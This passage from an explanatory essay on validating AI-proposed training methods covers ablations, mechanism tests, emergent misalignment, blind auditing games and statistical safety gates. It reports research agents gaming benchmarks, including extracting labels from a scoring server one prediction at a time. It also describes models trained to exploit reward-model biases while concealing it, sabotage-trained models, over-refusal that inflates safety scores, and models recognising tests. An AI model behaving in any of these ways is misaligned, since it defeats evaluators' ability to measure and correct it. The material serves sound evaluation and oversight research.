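Experimenters can look for such a trend by repeating the ablation at several sizes. Suppose that removing the weights costs 0.9 points at 100 million parameters, 0.7 at 320 million and 0.5 at 1 billion, with ten seeds per arm at each size. With a standard deviation of 0.6 between seeds, each drop has a standard error of 0.27. A straight line through the three results, with sizes on a logarithmic scale, predicts a drop of 0.1 at 10 billion parameters. That size is three steps above the middle one, so the standard error of the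 prediction is

SE = 0.27 × √(1/3 + 3²/2) ≈ 0.59

The 95% interval runs from about −1.1 to 1.3. The 60 small runs would use around a fifth as much compute as the large one, but they would not show whether the weights help, hurt or do nothing. The interval is also valid only if the trend stays straight, which no small run can confirm.

An ablation on a small model can also miss a real effect. A model with little capacity may not memorise many wrong labels, which leaves little for a rule against memorising to prevent. The ablation will then find no effect, even if the rule works as described in a larger model. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents make a related mistake. The agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-made or synthetic data sets and presented underpowered negative results as real findings. Before trusting a null result, the experimenter should check that the problem the component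 is meant to solve occurs in the small model.

The large run itself can provide some evidence. Engineers usually save copies of a model during training, and an experimenter can continue from a late copy twice, once with the weights and once without. If the last 5% of training is enough, the two branches together use a tenth of the compute of a full run. This comparison tests only the weights' effect at that stage, in a model that has already trained with them, so a small difference doesn't rule out a large effect earlier.

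Developers can also measure the intermediate quantity as the large model trains. If the proposer predicted that the model would repeat 30% of the wrong labels and it repeats 60%, developers can reject the explanation without a second run. A result of 30% would be weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many wrong labels the same model would have repeated without the rule.

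## Testing the mechanism's predictions under new conditions

An ablation changes the method under fixed conditions. The experimenter can also leave the method unchanged and run it on other data, in a larger model or for longer, because a true explanation should predict those results too. A regime-shift check tests such a prediction in a condition that the proposer did not use to justify the mechanism.

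On a data set whose labels people have corrected, the weighting rule should bring no gain if it works by discounting wrong labels. If it works by shrinking the training steps, it should gain about 1.4 points there as well, provided that the baseline's learning rate is equally badly set. Suppose ten seeds on each side show a gain of 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.36. If the noise is normal, then

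P(1.2 | steps) / P(1.2 | labels) = exp[ (1.2² − 0.2²) / (2 × 0.36²) ] ≈ 220

An approver who started with odds of 3 to 1 for the wrong-label account should now put them at more than 70 to 1 against it.

### Telling muons from electrons

Eulig proposed the check after studying AI agents that analysed a simulated particle detector consisting of a light sensor in ice. Fast charged particles give off a flash called Cherenkov light, and the sensor records when each photon arrives. A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so light from one short stretch of its track reaches the sensor almost directly, in a sharp burst. Scattered photons and light from secondary electrons arrive later. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The agents had to find out whether photon arrival times at a single sensor are enough to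 distinguish a muon from an electron.

One measure that works is the early fraction, the share of an event's photons that arrive within a short time W of the first one:

f(W) = (photons with t − t_first < W) / (all photons in the event)

With W at 1 nanosecond, the early fraction averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons that pass 10 metres from the sensor. It is also clearly higher for muons at 20 metres, but at 25 metres only about four photons arrive per event, too few for a reliable answer from one run. The standard deviation of the arrival times, an alternative measure, is larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres but about equal for the two particles at 10 metres.

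Eulig ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6, five for each of four prompts, and eight with two Gemini models, one for each pairing of model and prompt. The last two columns count the episodes in which the result looked right but the explanation was wrong.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | The question and the simulator | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
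| Five steps | The question and a required procedure, including a list of what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Answer supplied | The definition of the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Planted belief | Both measures, with a false claim that electrons have the higher early fraction | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

An episode counted only if the result held up on the agent's own data and the explanation either contradicted that data or was presented as holding beyond the conditions that supported it. Claude's count of zero under the five-step procedure is less encouraging than it looks, because four of the five agents switched from timing to the number of photons or a statistical classifier and so had no explanation of the timing that could be wrong.

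### Explanations that the agents' own data contradicted

The three open-ended agents independently made the same mistake. Instead of a fixed window, they used the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. At 10 metres this window held 92% of an electron event's photons and 69% of a muon event's. The agents attributed the difference to the electron's compact shower, which they said produces a sharper leading edge. By 25 metres both shares were 51%.

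The three agents' measure was responding to the number of photons. At close range an electron event has about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so it more often includes a very late one, which stretches the time range and puts the other photons in its first quarter. With a fixed window of 1 nanosecond, muons score higher than electrons on the same data, but none of the agents tried this. They noticed and reported that the separation faded with distance, but they were still wrong about why the measure works.

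All five Claude agents that received the planted belief rejected it, because their data showed an early fraction about twice as high for muons as for electrons at 10 and 20 metres. One of them then chose the spread as its main measure, arguing that the geometry of a muon's track spreads its light over 10–15 nanoseconds. A geometric effect should separate the two particles most at 10 metres, but the agent's table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons at that distance. The agent also dismissed the early fraction because the difference supposedly changed direction between distances, although its table showed a higher early fraction for muons at all three. An agent that rejects someone else's false belief may still examine its own explanation less carefully.

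The three Gemini cases also relied on the spread. Gemini Flash predicted that electrons would have the larger spread at every distance, but its data showed the opposite at 20 and 25 metres. Gemini Pro argued that muons have the larger spread and set a threshold to select them, but at 10 metres that threshold favoured electrons. In the planted-belief condition, Flash reported that its ordering had reversed at 25 metres but still called the measure robust. Eulig left out another Gemini episode because the answer was wrong. The agent reported near-complete separation at 10 metres, but its data separated the particles little better than chance at that distance.

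### The check in four steps

Eulig's procedure is short:

1. Extract the mechanism from the agent's report.
2. Turn it into a signed prediction, an inequality such as "muons have a larger spread than electrons", for one nearby condition that the agent did not use to choose its measure.
3. Look for data from that condition in the agent's records, or run the experiment.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone accepts it. If it holds, the mechanism is consistent with this one test.

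The check compares against a measurement, so a persuasive argument doesn't affect the result. Using data the agents already had, it caught the three Gemini cases and the Claude agent that defended the spread. For the three open-ended cases, Eulig used a companion recomputation, which calculates an established measure on the same data and compares it with the explanation. The measure here was the fixed-window early fraction, and it contradicted all three explanations. Recomputation works only if somebody already knows a sound measure, so it suits replication better than discovery.

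The two checks together caught all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after he had classified the episodes, so the result is not a detection rate. He also classified every episode himself. Twenty-eight episodes on one simulated detector can show that such failures occur, but not how common they are.

His data also suggest that predicting only which quantity will be larger is too weak a test. The Claude agent's claim that muons have the larger spread was correct at 10 metres, by 0.21 nanoseconds, but it still failed because the explanation implied a much larger difference. Noise can also reverse the order in a single run. Flash's reversal at 25 metres was a fluctuation in one run of 50 events, and muons again had the larger spread when Eulig pooled the runs. The order reversed in 5 of 26 single runs at 25 metres and in 10 of 25 at 10 metres. A regime-shift check therefore needs a predicted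 effect size and repeated runs, as an ablation does. For the weighting rule, the approver could decide in advance that a gain above 0.7 points on clean labels counts against the wrong-label account.

### Who should derive the prediction

Working out what a mechanism predicts is the step that AI models find hardest. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated gene networks, each with one hidden fault. The agents could experiment on a network before naming the fault and proposing a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty but named the right fault in only 55% of them. A repair can succeed without the right diagnosis because a change elsewhere in the network can compensate for the fault.

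The agents often failed to identify the fault despite having relevant evidence. In 91% of the sessions where an experiment could rule out a rival cause, they ran at least one such experiment, yet they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. The researchers then gave seven models the same experimental records. When the records came with two candidate causes and the result expected from each, the models chose the right cause 88–100% of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, accuracy fell to 51–74%.

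The models also read too much into uninformative results. When two causes predicted nearly the same outcome, most models picked the one whose prediction was numerically closer to the result instead of concluding that the experiment couldn't distinguish them. The study used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and older models, so the newest ones may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a person should derive the prediction, or at least check that the rival explanation predicts something clearly different. A model can then compare the prediction with the result.

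### What a pass or a failure is worth

The check relies on a true explanation being useful under new conditions, and *Unsatz* (2026) offers some direct evidence that it is. Language-model agents experimented on invented worlds and wrote programs to reproduce the worlds' behaviour. Agents that had a correct program for one world solved a related world with the same mechanism in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. A correct program helped little in a control world that lacked the mechanism, where the counts were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64.

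But a wrong explanation can also predict correctly. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) altered familiar physical laws, for instance making gravity weaken with the 2.3 power of distance instead of the square. An agent had to infer each law from observations. Chauhan then tested the agent's law on a continuation of the same motion and on a new starting point, and checked separately whether it was the right law.

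| | Right law | Wrong law |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions pass** | 4 | 6 |
| **Predictions fail** | 3 | 7 |

In the worlds with air resistance, all five laws passed the prediction test but only one was right. In one of these trials, the agent's own fit favoured an exponent near 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent reported the familiar value of 1 because it was simpler. For gravity, four laws were right but only one passed. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the fitted constants may have accumulated over many orbits. These counts come from an unfinished study of one agent. Of 60 planned trials, 22 had been graded, and the grading program could not read two of those.

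*CausaLab* (2026) measured a similar gap in tasks about causes and effects. From observation alone, GPT-5.2 predicted outcomes with 92% accuracy but scored only 0.47 out of 1 for identifying which variables affect which. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% while its score for identifying causal links rose to 0.80.

Passing a test is weak evidence for the mechanism unless the rival explanations predict a failure. If the weighting rule brings no gain on clean labels, this rules out step size as the explanation. But the people who corrected the labels may also have removed garbled text, which could explain the missing gain. To separate these explanations, an approver would need to correct the labels and leave the garbled text in. A failure also needs checking, because a numerical prediction can be wrong even when the mechanism is correct if someone estimated its constants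 badly.

### Longer runs and larger models

A longer training run is one of the easiest new conditions to test. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve a small language model's training program in 10-minute trials. They then ran six of the resulting programs for an hour each. One produced a model in 30 minutes that was as good as the original program's model at about 48 minutes, and it stayed ahead until about minute 51. By the end of the hour, the original was ahead of all six.

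The researchers attribute the lost advantage to the learning rate, which in that program had dropped to its minimum after about 27 minutes. If they are right, stretching the schedule to fit the hour should restore at least some of the advantage. If it doesn't, another part of the program must work only in short runs.

Some changes help under some conditions and hurt under others. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) followed an agent that designed image classifiers for about ten weeks. Removing drop-path, which randomly skips parts of the network during training, raised accuracy by 0.46 points on a 10-category task with a 5.8-million-parameter model, but lowered it by 0.60 points on a 100-category task with a 22-million-parameter model. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, hurt in the small setting and helped in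 the large one.

The agent carried its old settings into the new phase and re-examined them only after a person told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the drop-path reversal to model size and the mixup reversal to the number of categories. These two factors changed together, so the results can't confirm either explanation. If both are right, a large model on the 10-category task should still benefit from drop-path because of its size and still do worse with mixup because of the number of categories.

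### Training a strong model with a weak one

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported a test of AI-proposed training methods on new tasks and at production scale. The problem was how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supply the labels, as people might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

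PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help. If w were 60% and c were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean that s was 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 would mean that s was 79.4%.

The two main results come from a task of judging which of two chat answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents because they could send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so the test data was not strictly held out.

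The researchers then tested two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and code, retuning the settings without changing the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human-tuned baseline. Whatever makes it work is therefore not specific to chat preferences, but these scores don't show which part of the method is responsible.

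The other idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which are much poorer on code. This suggests that the method worked largely by drawing on the strong model's existing knowledge rather than by making better use of the weak labels. The explanation came after the result, so it needs a separate test. If the explanation is right, the method should succeed on code with a strong model whose predictions about code are good before training.

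For a trial at production scale, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 and a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, not the one that had scored 0.97. (Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective method, but the technical report is more specific.) The method corrects the weak model's labels using Bayes' rule:

P(y | label, m) ∝ P(label | y) × P(y | m)

Here y is the correct answer and m is the strong model's margin for one option over the other. As a simplified example, suppose the weak model is right 70% of the time and picks option A. If the strong model assigns A a 10% probability, the combined probability of A is 21%, and the label flips to B. If the strong model assigns A a 50% probability, the combined probability is 70%, and the label stays A.

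The trial produced a gain of 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the strong model's margins, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. The formula predicts this failure when margins are weak, so the result is consistent with the mechanism. It doesn't confirm the mechanism, though, because a method that worked for some other reason could also have failed to transfer. The researchers had asked the model to choose between A and B immediately, and they suggest that letting it reason first might strengthen the margins. If the margins improved and the gain still didn't appear, that would be evidence against their explanation.

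One null result in a production trial doesn't show that AI-proposed methods fail in general. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model, though that work addressed a different problem with different methods.

### Shortcuts that survive a new test

The agents in the April study also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent ignored the weak model and chose the most common answer to each question, because that answer was usually correct. On code, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs against tests. They also grouped programs by the model that had written them and found which groups were more often correct. Some extracted the correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction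 at a time and seeing how the score changed.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but Wen and colleagues add that ideas exploiting patterns in the mathematics and code data also passed tests on unfamiliar questions. Those tests used harder programming problems and questions from a different mathematics competition. A method that just picks the most common answer will pass if that answer is usually right on the new questions too.

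The new condition therefore has to break the suspected shortcut. An experimenter could collect mathematics questions whose most common answer is wrong. A method that learns from the weak model's supervision should keep some of its advantage on them, while the shortcut should fail completely. This test requires someone to suspect the shortcut, and none of the researchers had predicted the ones the agents found. The researchers recommend trying each idea on entirely new data sets, which may break a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

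### Whether held-out scores are enough

Some people would skip testing the mechanism and judge a change only by its outcomes. A developer wants methods that work, and held-out tests measure whether they do. Testing the explanation takes time and compute that could go into trying more methods. In Anthropic's August study, Chen and colleagues made a related argument for automating research on measurable alignment failures, because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works without relying on fallible human judgement.

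Eulig accepts that outcomes alone are enough when the conditions of use match those of the test. But he objects that a scientific claim usually extends to conditions nobody has sampled. For example, the open-ended agents' measure would have passed any number of held-out tests at 10 metres. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) goes further and calls for assessing agents' reasoning directly, because agents often ignore evidence they have gathered or keep a hypothesis that the data contradicts.

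How much work these checks take is disputed, and the answer depends on the field. Eulig's check took at most one more simulation, and in his cases the data already existed. The clean-label check on the weighting rule takes 20 training runs and a data set corrected by hand.

Held-out scores are enough if they measure the behaviour that matters, and if the developer will retest the method on each new model and kind of data and can withdraw it if it performs poorly. In that situation, a direct test is better than reasoning from an explanation, even a correct one, as Chauhan's gravity trials show. Scores are not enough when the developer has to predict how the method will perform in order to approve it, for instance before a training run that the developer can afford only once. They are also not enough for researchers who want to build on the explanation, as with batch normalisation.

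Wen and colleagues still found the agents' ideas understandable and much quicker to check than to invent. They expect this to change if developers reward research agents only for outcomes, and they suggest also training the agents to make their ideas legible. Legible ideas would make it easier to extract a mechanism and derive a prediction from it. But rewarding explanations that people find clear could also produce clear but false ones, so each explanation would still need to be tested against new data.

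## Searching for side effects the proposal does not mention

If the weighting rule has passed every test so far, the explanation about wrong labels is probably correct. That explanation can still be incomplete, because the rule may also give less weight to correct examples that train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

The experimenter already has models trained with and without the rule, so measuring refusals in both takes little extra compute. Knowing what else to measure is harder, because training can change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data.

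### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on examples of insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then answered questions unrelated to programming by suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not produce it, nor did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. These matched controls suggest that training on code was not enough to cause it.

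The effect has been replicated, but not consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with two seeds each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed, so a single run of each could have been misleading. The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Stopping early did not work when the models were trained on reckless medical advice, because all 12 became misaligned on the same tests early in training.

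A refusal test can miss emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice until it gave harmful answers to harmless questions. StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, gave no strong signal of the problem. Emergent misalignment is partly separate from compliance with harmful requests, and other kinds of damage are partly separate too. Schreiber and Goldstein found both general misalignment and a loss of truthfulness in only 5 of 15 affected cases.

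Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 data sets. They expressed each change as a share of the room for getting worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. Averaged over the models, insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that most studies use, but discrimination had moved 18% of the way to the worst possible rate. A data set of bad mathematics also scored zero, while deception had moved 31% of the way. Each combination of model and data set had only one training run, so some of these shifts may be noise between seeds. Still, an approver who relied on the usual questions would have seen no problem with either data set.

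Similarity to the training data can help in choosing which prompts to check for side effects. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded a model's internal activity before fine-tuning, on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts. The closer a test prompt was to the average training prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set. That average is a little inflated because it uses the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest, but the pattern held across many layers. This suggests testing the weighting rule first on prompts that resemble the high-loss examples.

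### Harmless training and deliberate removal

Insecure code and reckless medical advice are bad examples to learn from, so the effects of training on them are weak evidence about an ordinary change such as the weighting rule. But in 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning even on benign data could make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in conventional models.

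The size of this effect seems to depend on the data and the training settings. As controls, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on the prompts from their harmful data sets, paired with good answers, and misbehaviour hardly changed. They used a single, fairly gentle training configuration, so their result doesn't show that benign data is safe in general. The 2023 finding is still a reason for an approver to measure refusals after any fine-tuning, but not to expect a large drop.

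Removing one behaviour can also alter others. Some people who modify open models use abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove the internal direction associated with refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether this also changes decisions on a task that the original models never refused. Two models and their abliterated versions made 21,600 predictions of whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks.

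The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen. The same edit can have different side effects in different model families. Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism in advance, so that result is the most reliable of these. But he did not test a version with a random direction removed, so any edit of the same size might have made the models more optimistic.

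### Comparing the two models

The search can start with a broad set of safety and capability tests, run on several seeds of the model with and without the change. Comparing the new model only with the one before training would mix the effects of the change with those of training in general. The set should include capability tests even if the main concern is safety. In the experiments of Domingues and colleagues, the model with the largest rise in misbehaviour had also lost 6.7 points of capability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

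Reusing another model's fine-tuning settings can also sharply reduce capability. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an AI agent that fine-tunes models to correct safety failures. A Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12% when they fine-tuned it with settings that had suited a Qwen model.

Open-ended audits can find problems that nobody thought to write a fixed test for. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, one AI model invents a scenario and holds a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model then rates the transcript. Unlike a fixed list of questions, the auditor can follow up on a strange answer. But the auditor starts from written instructions about what to look for, and the judge scores only certain kinds of behaviour.

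An approver can also give both models the same prompts and read the answers that differ most. The approver doesn't need a theory about what went wrong, but both models must receive exactly the same input. In Fafuła's first run, the abliterated Gemma model came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions. He found the fault by checking the input piece by piece, then discarded the run and repeated it. Otherwise he could have attributed the effect of a formatting error to abliteration.

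Some tools compare what happens inside the models. Anthropic has developed activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe internal activity in words, and introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. These tools can suggest what to test, but their descriptions may be wrong, so the approver should confirm any suspicion by testing the model's behaviour.

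Finally, testers who have not read the proposal should look for anything odd, because someone who has read the explanation about wrong labels will tend to test things related to labels. The testers should receive the two models without being told which is which, along with a second pair that differ only in their random seed. People looking for oddities usually find some, and the second pair shows roughly how many arise by chance.

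### How often blind audits succeed

Anthropic held a blind auditing game in 2025 to test whether investigators could find a problem they knew nothing about. Four human teams examined a model with a hidden objective. Developers often train language models using a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters and has its own biases. Anthropic had trained the model in the game to exploit such biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it would add film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places to its answers because a biased reward model would score those answers higher.

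A person can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated it with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, and combining findings from many parallel agents raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were both key to winning. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

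How well a technique works depends on how the hidden behaviour got into the model. In the original game, having the model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples. The same technique revealed almost nothing after Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist questioning.

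*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive flattery, and not to confess to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had a second AI model write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Giving the agent summaries of Petri audits produced a rate of 30.9%, slightly lower than with ordinary chat, although it helped with some behaviours that take several turns to appear.

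These rates imply that a clean audit should change an approver's mind only moderately. Suppose that one change in ten has a serious side effect, and that an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability of a side effect is still

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

An accidental side effect may be easier to find than the ones in AuditBench, because nobody has trained the model to hide it. More capable agents should also do better than Claude Haiku 4.5. But an audit in the benchmark counted as successful if any of its ten guesses was right, while an approver would have to investigate all ten.

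False alarms also matter, but a game in which every model has a problem can't measure them. In another blind game, Anthropic included two normal models and three that it had trained to sabotage its work, for instance by deleting data. A human auditor and an AI agent had to predict which models had been trained to sabotage. This was an easy case, however, because those models didn't try to hide the sabotage.

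### A gate that let large drops through

In Anthropic's August study of AI agents that correct alignment failures, every method had to pass a capability gate. Chen and colleagues used 300 questions from MMLU, which covers college-level knowledge, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three benchmarks lay entirely below the original model's interval.

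The best method for each of the ten alignment failures passed, yet the IFEval score fell in all ten cases. It fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points with the methods for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and hallucination. The fix for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points and also passed.

The reason is the width of the intervals. If a model scores about 70% on 200 prompts, the interval extends

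1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 6.4 points

on either side. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are almost 13 points apart. Chen and colleagues put the gate's blind spot at roughly 11 to 13 points, and acknowledge that it can rule out a collapse but can't certify that capability is unchanged.

A better calculation would have made the same 200 prompts more informative. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times that of one score, not twice, so at scores near 70% a direct test would flag any drop above about 9 points. That includes all five of the large IFEval drops. Because both models answered the same prompts, a paired test, which counts the prompts that only one of them got right, would probably have detected even smaller drops. All ten results were drops, which would be unlikely if the methods did no harm, even allowing for several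 of them starting from the same model.

### Gates against other side effects

Chen and colleagues added stricter conditions in a later trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Because a fix for one failure can worsen another, Sonnet 5 had to address all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. They also rejected solutions that made the model refuse more harmless requests or more aware of being tested, since either change can improve a safety score without making the model safer in use.

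Two week-long runs on open models, with similar gates, suggest how much these conditions matter. In the run on GLM-4-32B, agents submitted 340 models that received a score. Of these, 73 failed a gate, 69 of them because the model had begun to refuse too much. The highest-scoring submission was one of those 69. It reached 48.0 on a scale where 100 would mean perfect safety in all ten areas. The best submission that passed reached 21.6, so without the gate the top result would have been a less helpful model with more than twice that score.

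The gate against worsening another failure was much weaker. In the same run, 135 submissions made the model score as more willing to give harmful help. Many of these changes were small, and some were surely noise. The gate counted only statistically significant changes, and it rejected just two submissions for getting worse in any of the ten areas.

In the other run, on Qwen2.5-72B, the best of 227 submissions passed the over-refusal gate by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10. With that many attempts, such a narrow pass may be luck, so the approver should measure the winner's side effects again on new conversations.

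### How many prompts a safety gate needs

Safety gates need even more prompts than capability gates, because small differences matter more. A model that refuses 96% of dangerous requests instead of 98% answers twice as many of them. To detect this drop with 80% probability at the 5% significance level (two-sided), the experimenter needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

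prompts for each model. With 200 prompts, the test would miss the drop almost four times out of five. The prompts should also be different from one another, because ten answers to the same prompt contain less information than answers to ten prompts.

A test with no failures can still miss a rare side effect. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate near 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence level would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

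These figures cover only the variation between prompts. The runs with different seeds showed that retraining the same model can change the misalignment result. Testing more prompts won't reveal that variation.

A gate also needs a rule for uncertain results. The August gate passed a method unless the data proved a drop, so a smaller test would have passed even more methods. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any drop is acceptably small. The experimenter sets a margin in advance, which is the largest acceptable drop, and the change passes only if the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below it. Unlike an equivalence test, it sets no limit on improvement. With 200 IFEval prompts and scores near 70%, the interval extends 9 points on either side, so no method could have passed with a margin of 5 points unless its measured score had risen.

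Zhang and colleagues set their agent a tight limit of 1% on capability loss. In one result, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 52.9% to 52.4%, which is within the limit. But each score has an uncertainty of 2.5 points. If these are independent 95% intervals, the true loss could be as large as 4 points, so the result does not show that the true loss is within the limit.

The right margin depends on the harm. Two points may be acceptable on a mathematics benchmark, but the same margin for refusals allows twice as many harmful answers. If ten accepted changes may each lower a score by two points, the total loss could reach twenty, so the experimenter should compare every new model with a fixed reference as well as with its immediate predecessor.

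### Running many tests at once

A broad search creates false alarms. If a harmless change goes through 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one wrongly finds a difference is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests and an overall level of 5%, each test uses 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% but makes real side effects harder to detect. A non-inferiority gate instead tends to reject harmless changes, because a change must pass every test. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising that to roughly 80% requires a 99% chance of passing each test.

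The table gives the cost for a model that starts with a 98% refusal rate. The non-inferiority tests use a 95% confidence interval.

| Purpose of the test | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| Detect a drop to 96% | 1,140 |
| Detect it with a correction for 20 tests | 2,170 |
| Show that a harmless change costs less than 2 points | 770 |
| Show this with a 99% chance of success | 1,800 |

Searching in two stages often takes less testing. The experimenter first runs many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, treats any alarms as tentative, and repeats only those tests with new prompts and seeds. This limits false alarms, but the second stage cannot catch a side effect that the first one missed. The few behaviours that could do the most harm should therefore get a full-sized test whatever the first stage finds.

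### Models that recognise a test

This arithmetic assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose that it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 30 of 300 trials without a failure are informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use rises from 1% to almost 10%. The comparison between two models can also go wrong, because a change that makes a model better at recognising tests may improve its safety score while its behaviour in use stays the same or gets worse.

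The August study's gate on test awareness addresses this, but it relies on a judge that reads the conversations, and a model could recognise a test without giving any sign of it. More realistic tests reduce the dependence on such signs. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the Petri auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments. In comparisons with real conversations, the share of audits judged more realistic rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, which is mild evidence that the less realistic audits had not missed much cheating.

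A model can also pass tests because they lack the context that triggers its bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of three methods developers use to prevent emergent misalignment. All three reduced it, but some of the remaining misalignment appeared only after particular prompts, including harmless ones. A refusal test for the weighting rule should therefore include dangerous requests in the styles and languages of the high-loss examples, as well as the standard English ones.

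## What adversarial reviewers catch and miss

Each test of the weighting rule so far has dealt with a rival explanation that somebody had already thought of. An adversarial reviewer is a person, team or model instructed to refute the stated mechanism by thinking of new ones. The reviewer must supply a rival explanation and an experiment for which it and the stated mechanism predict different results, rather than just call the stated mechanism unconvincing.

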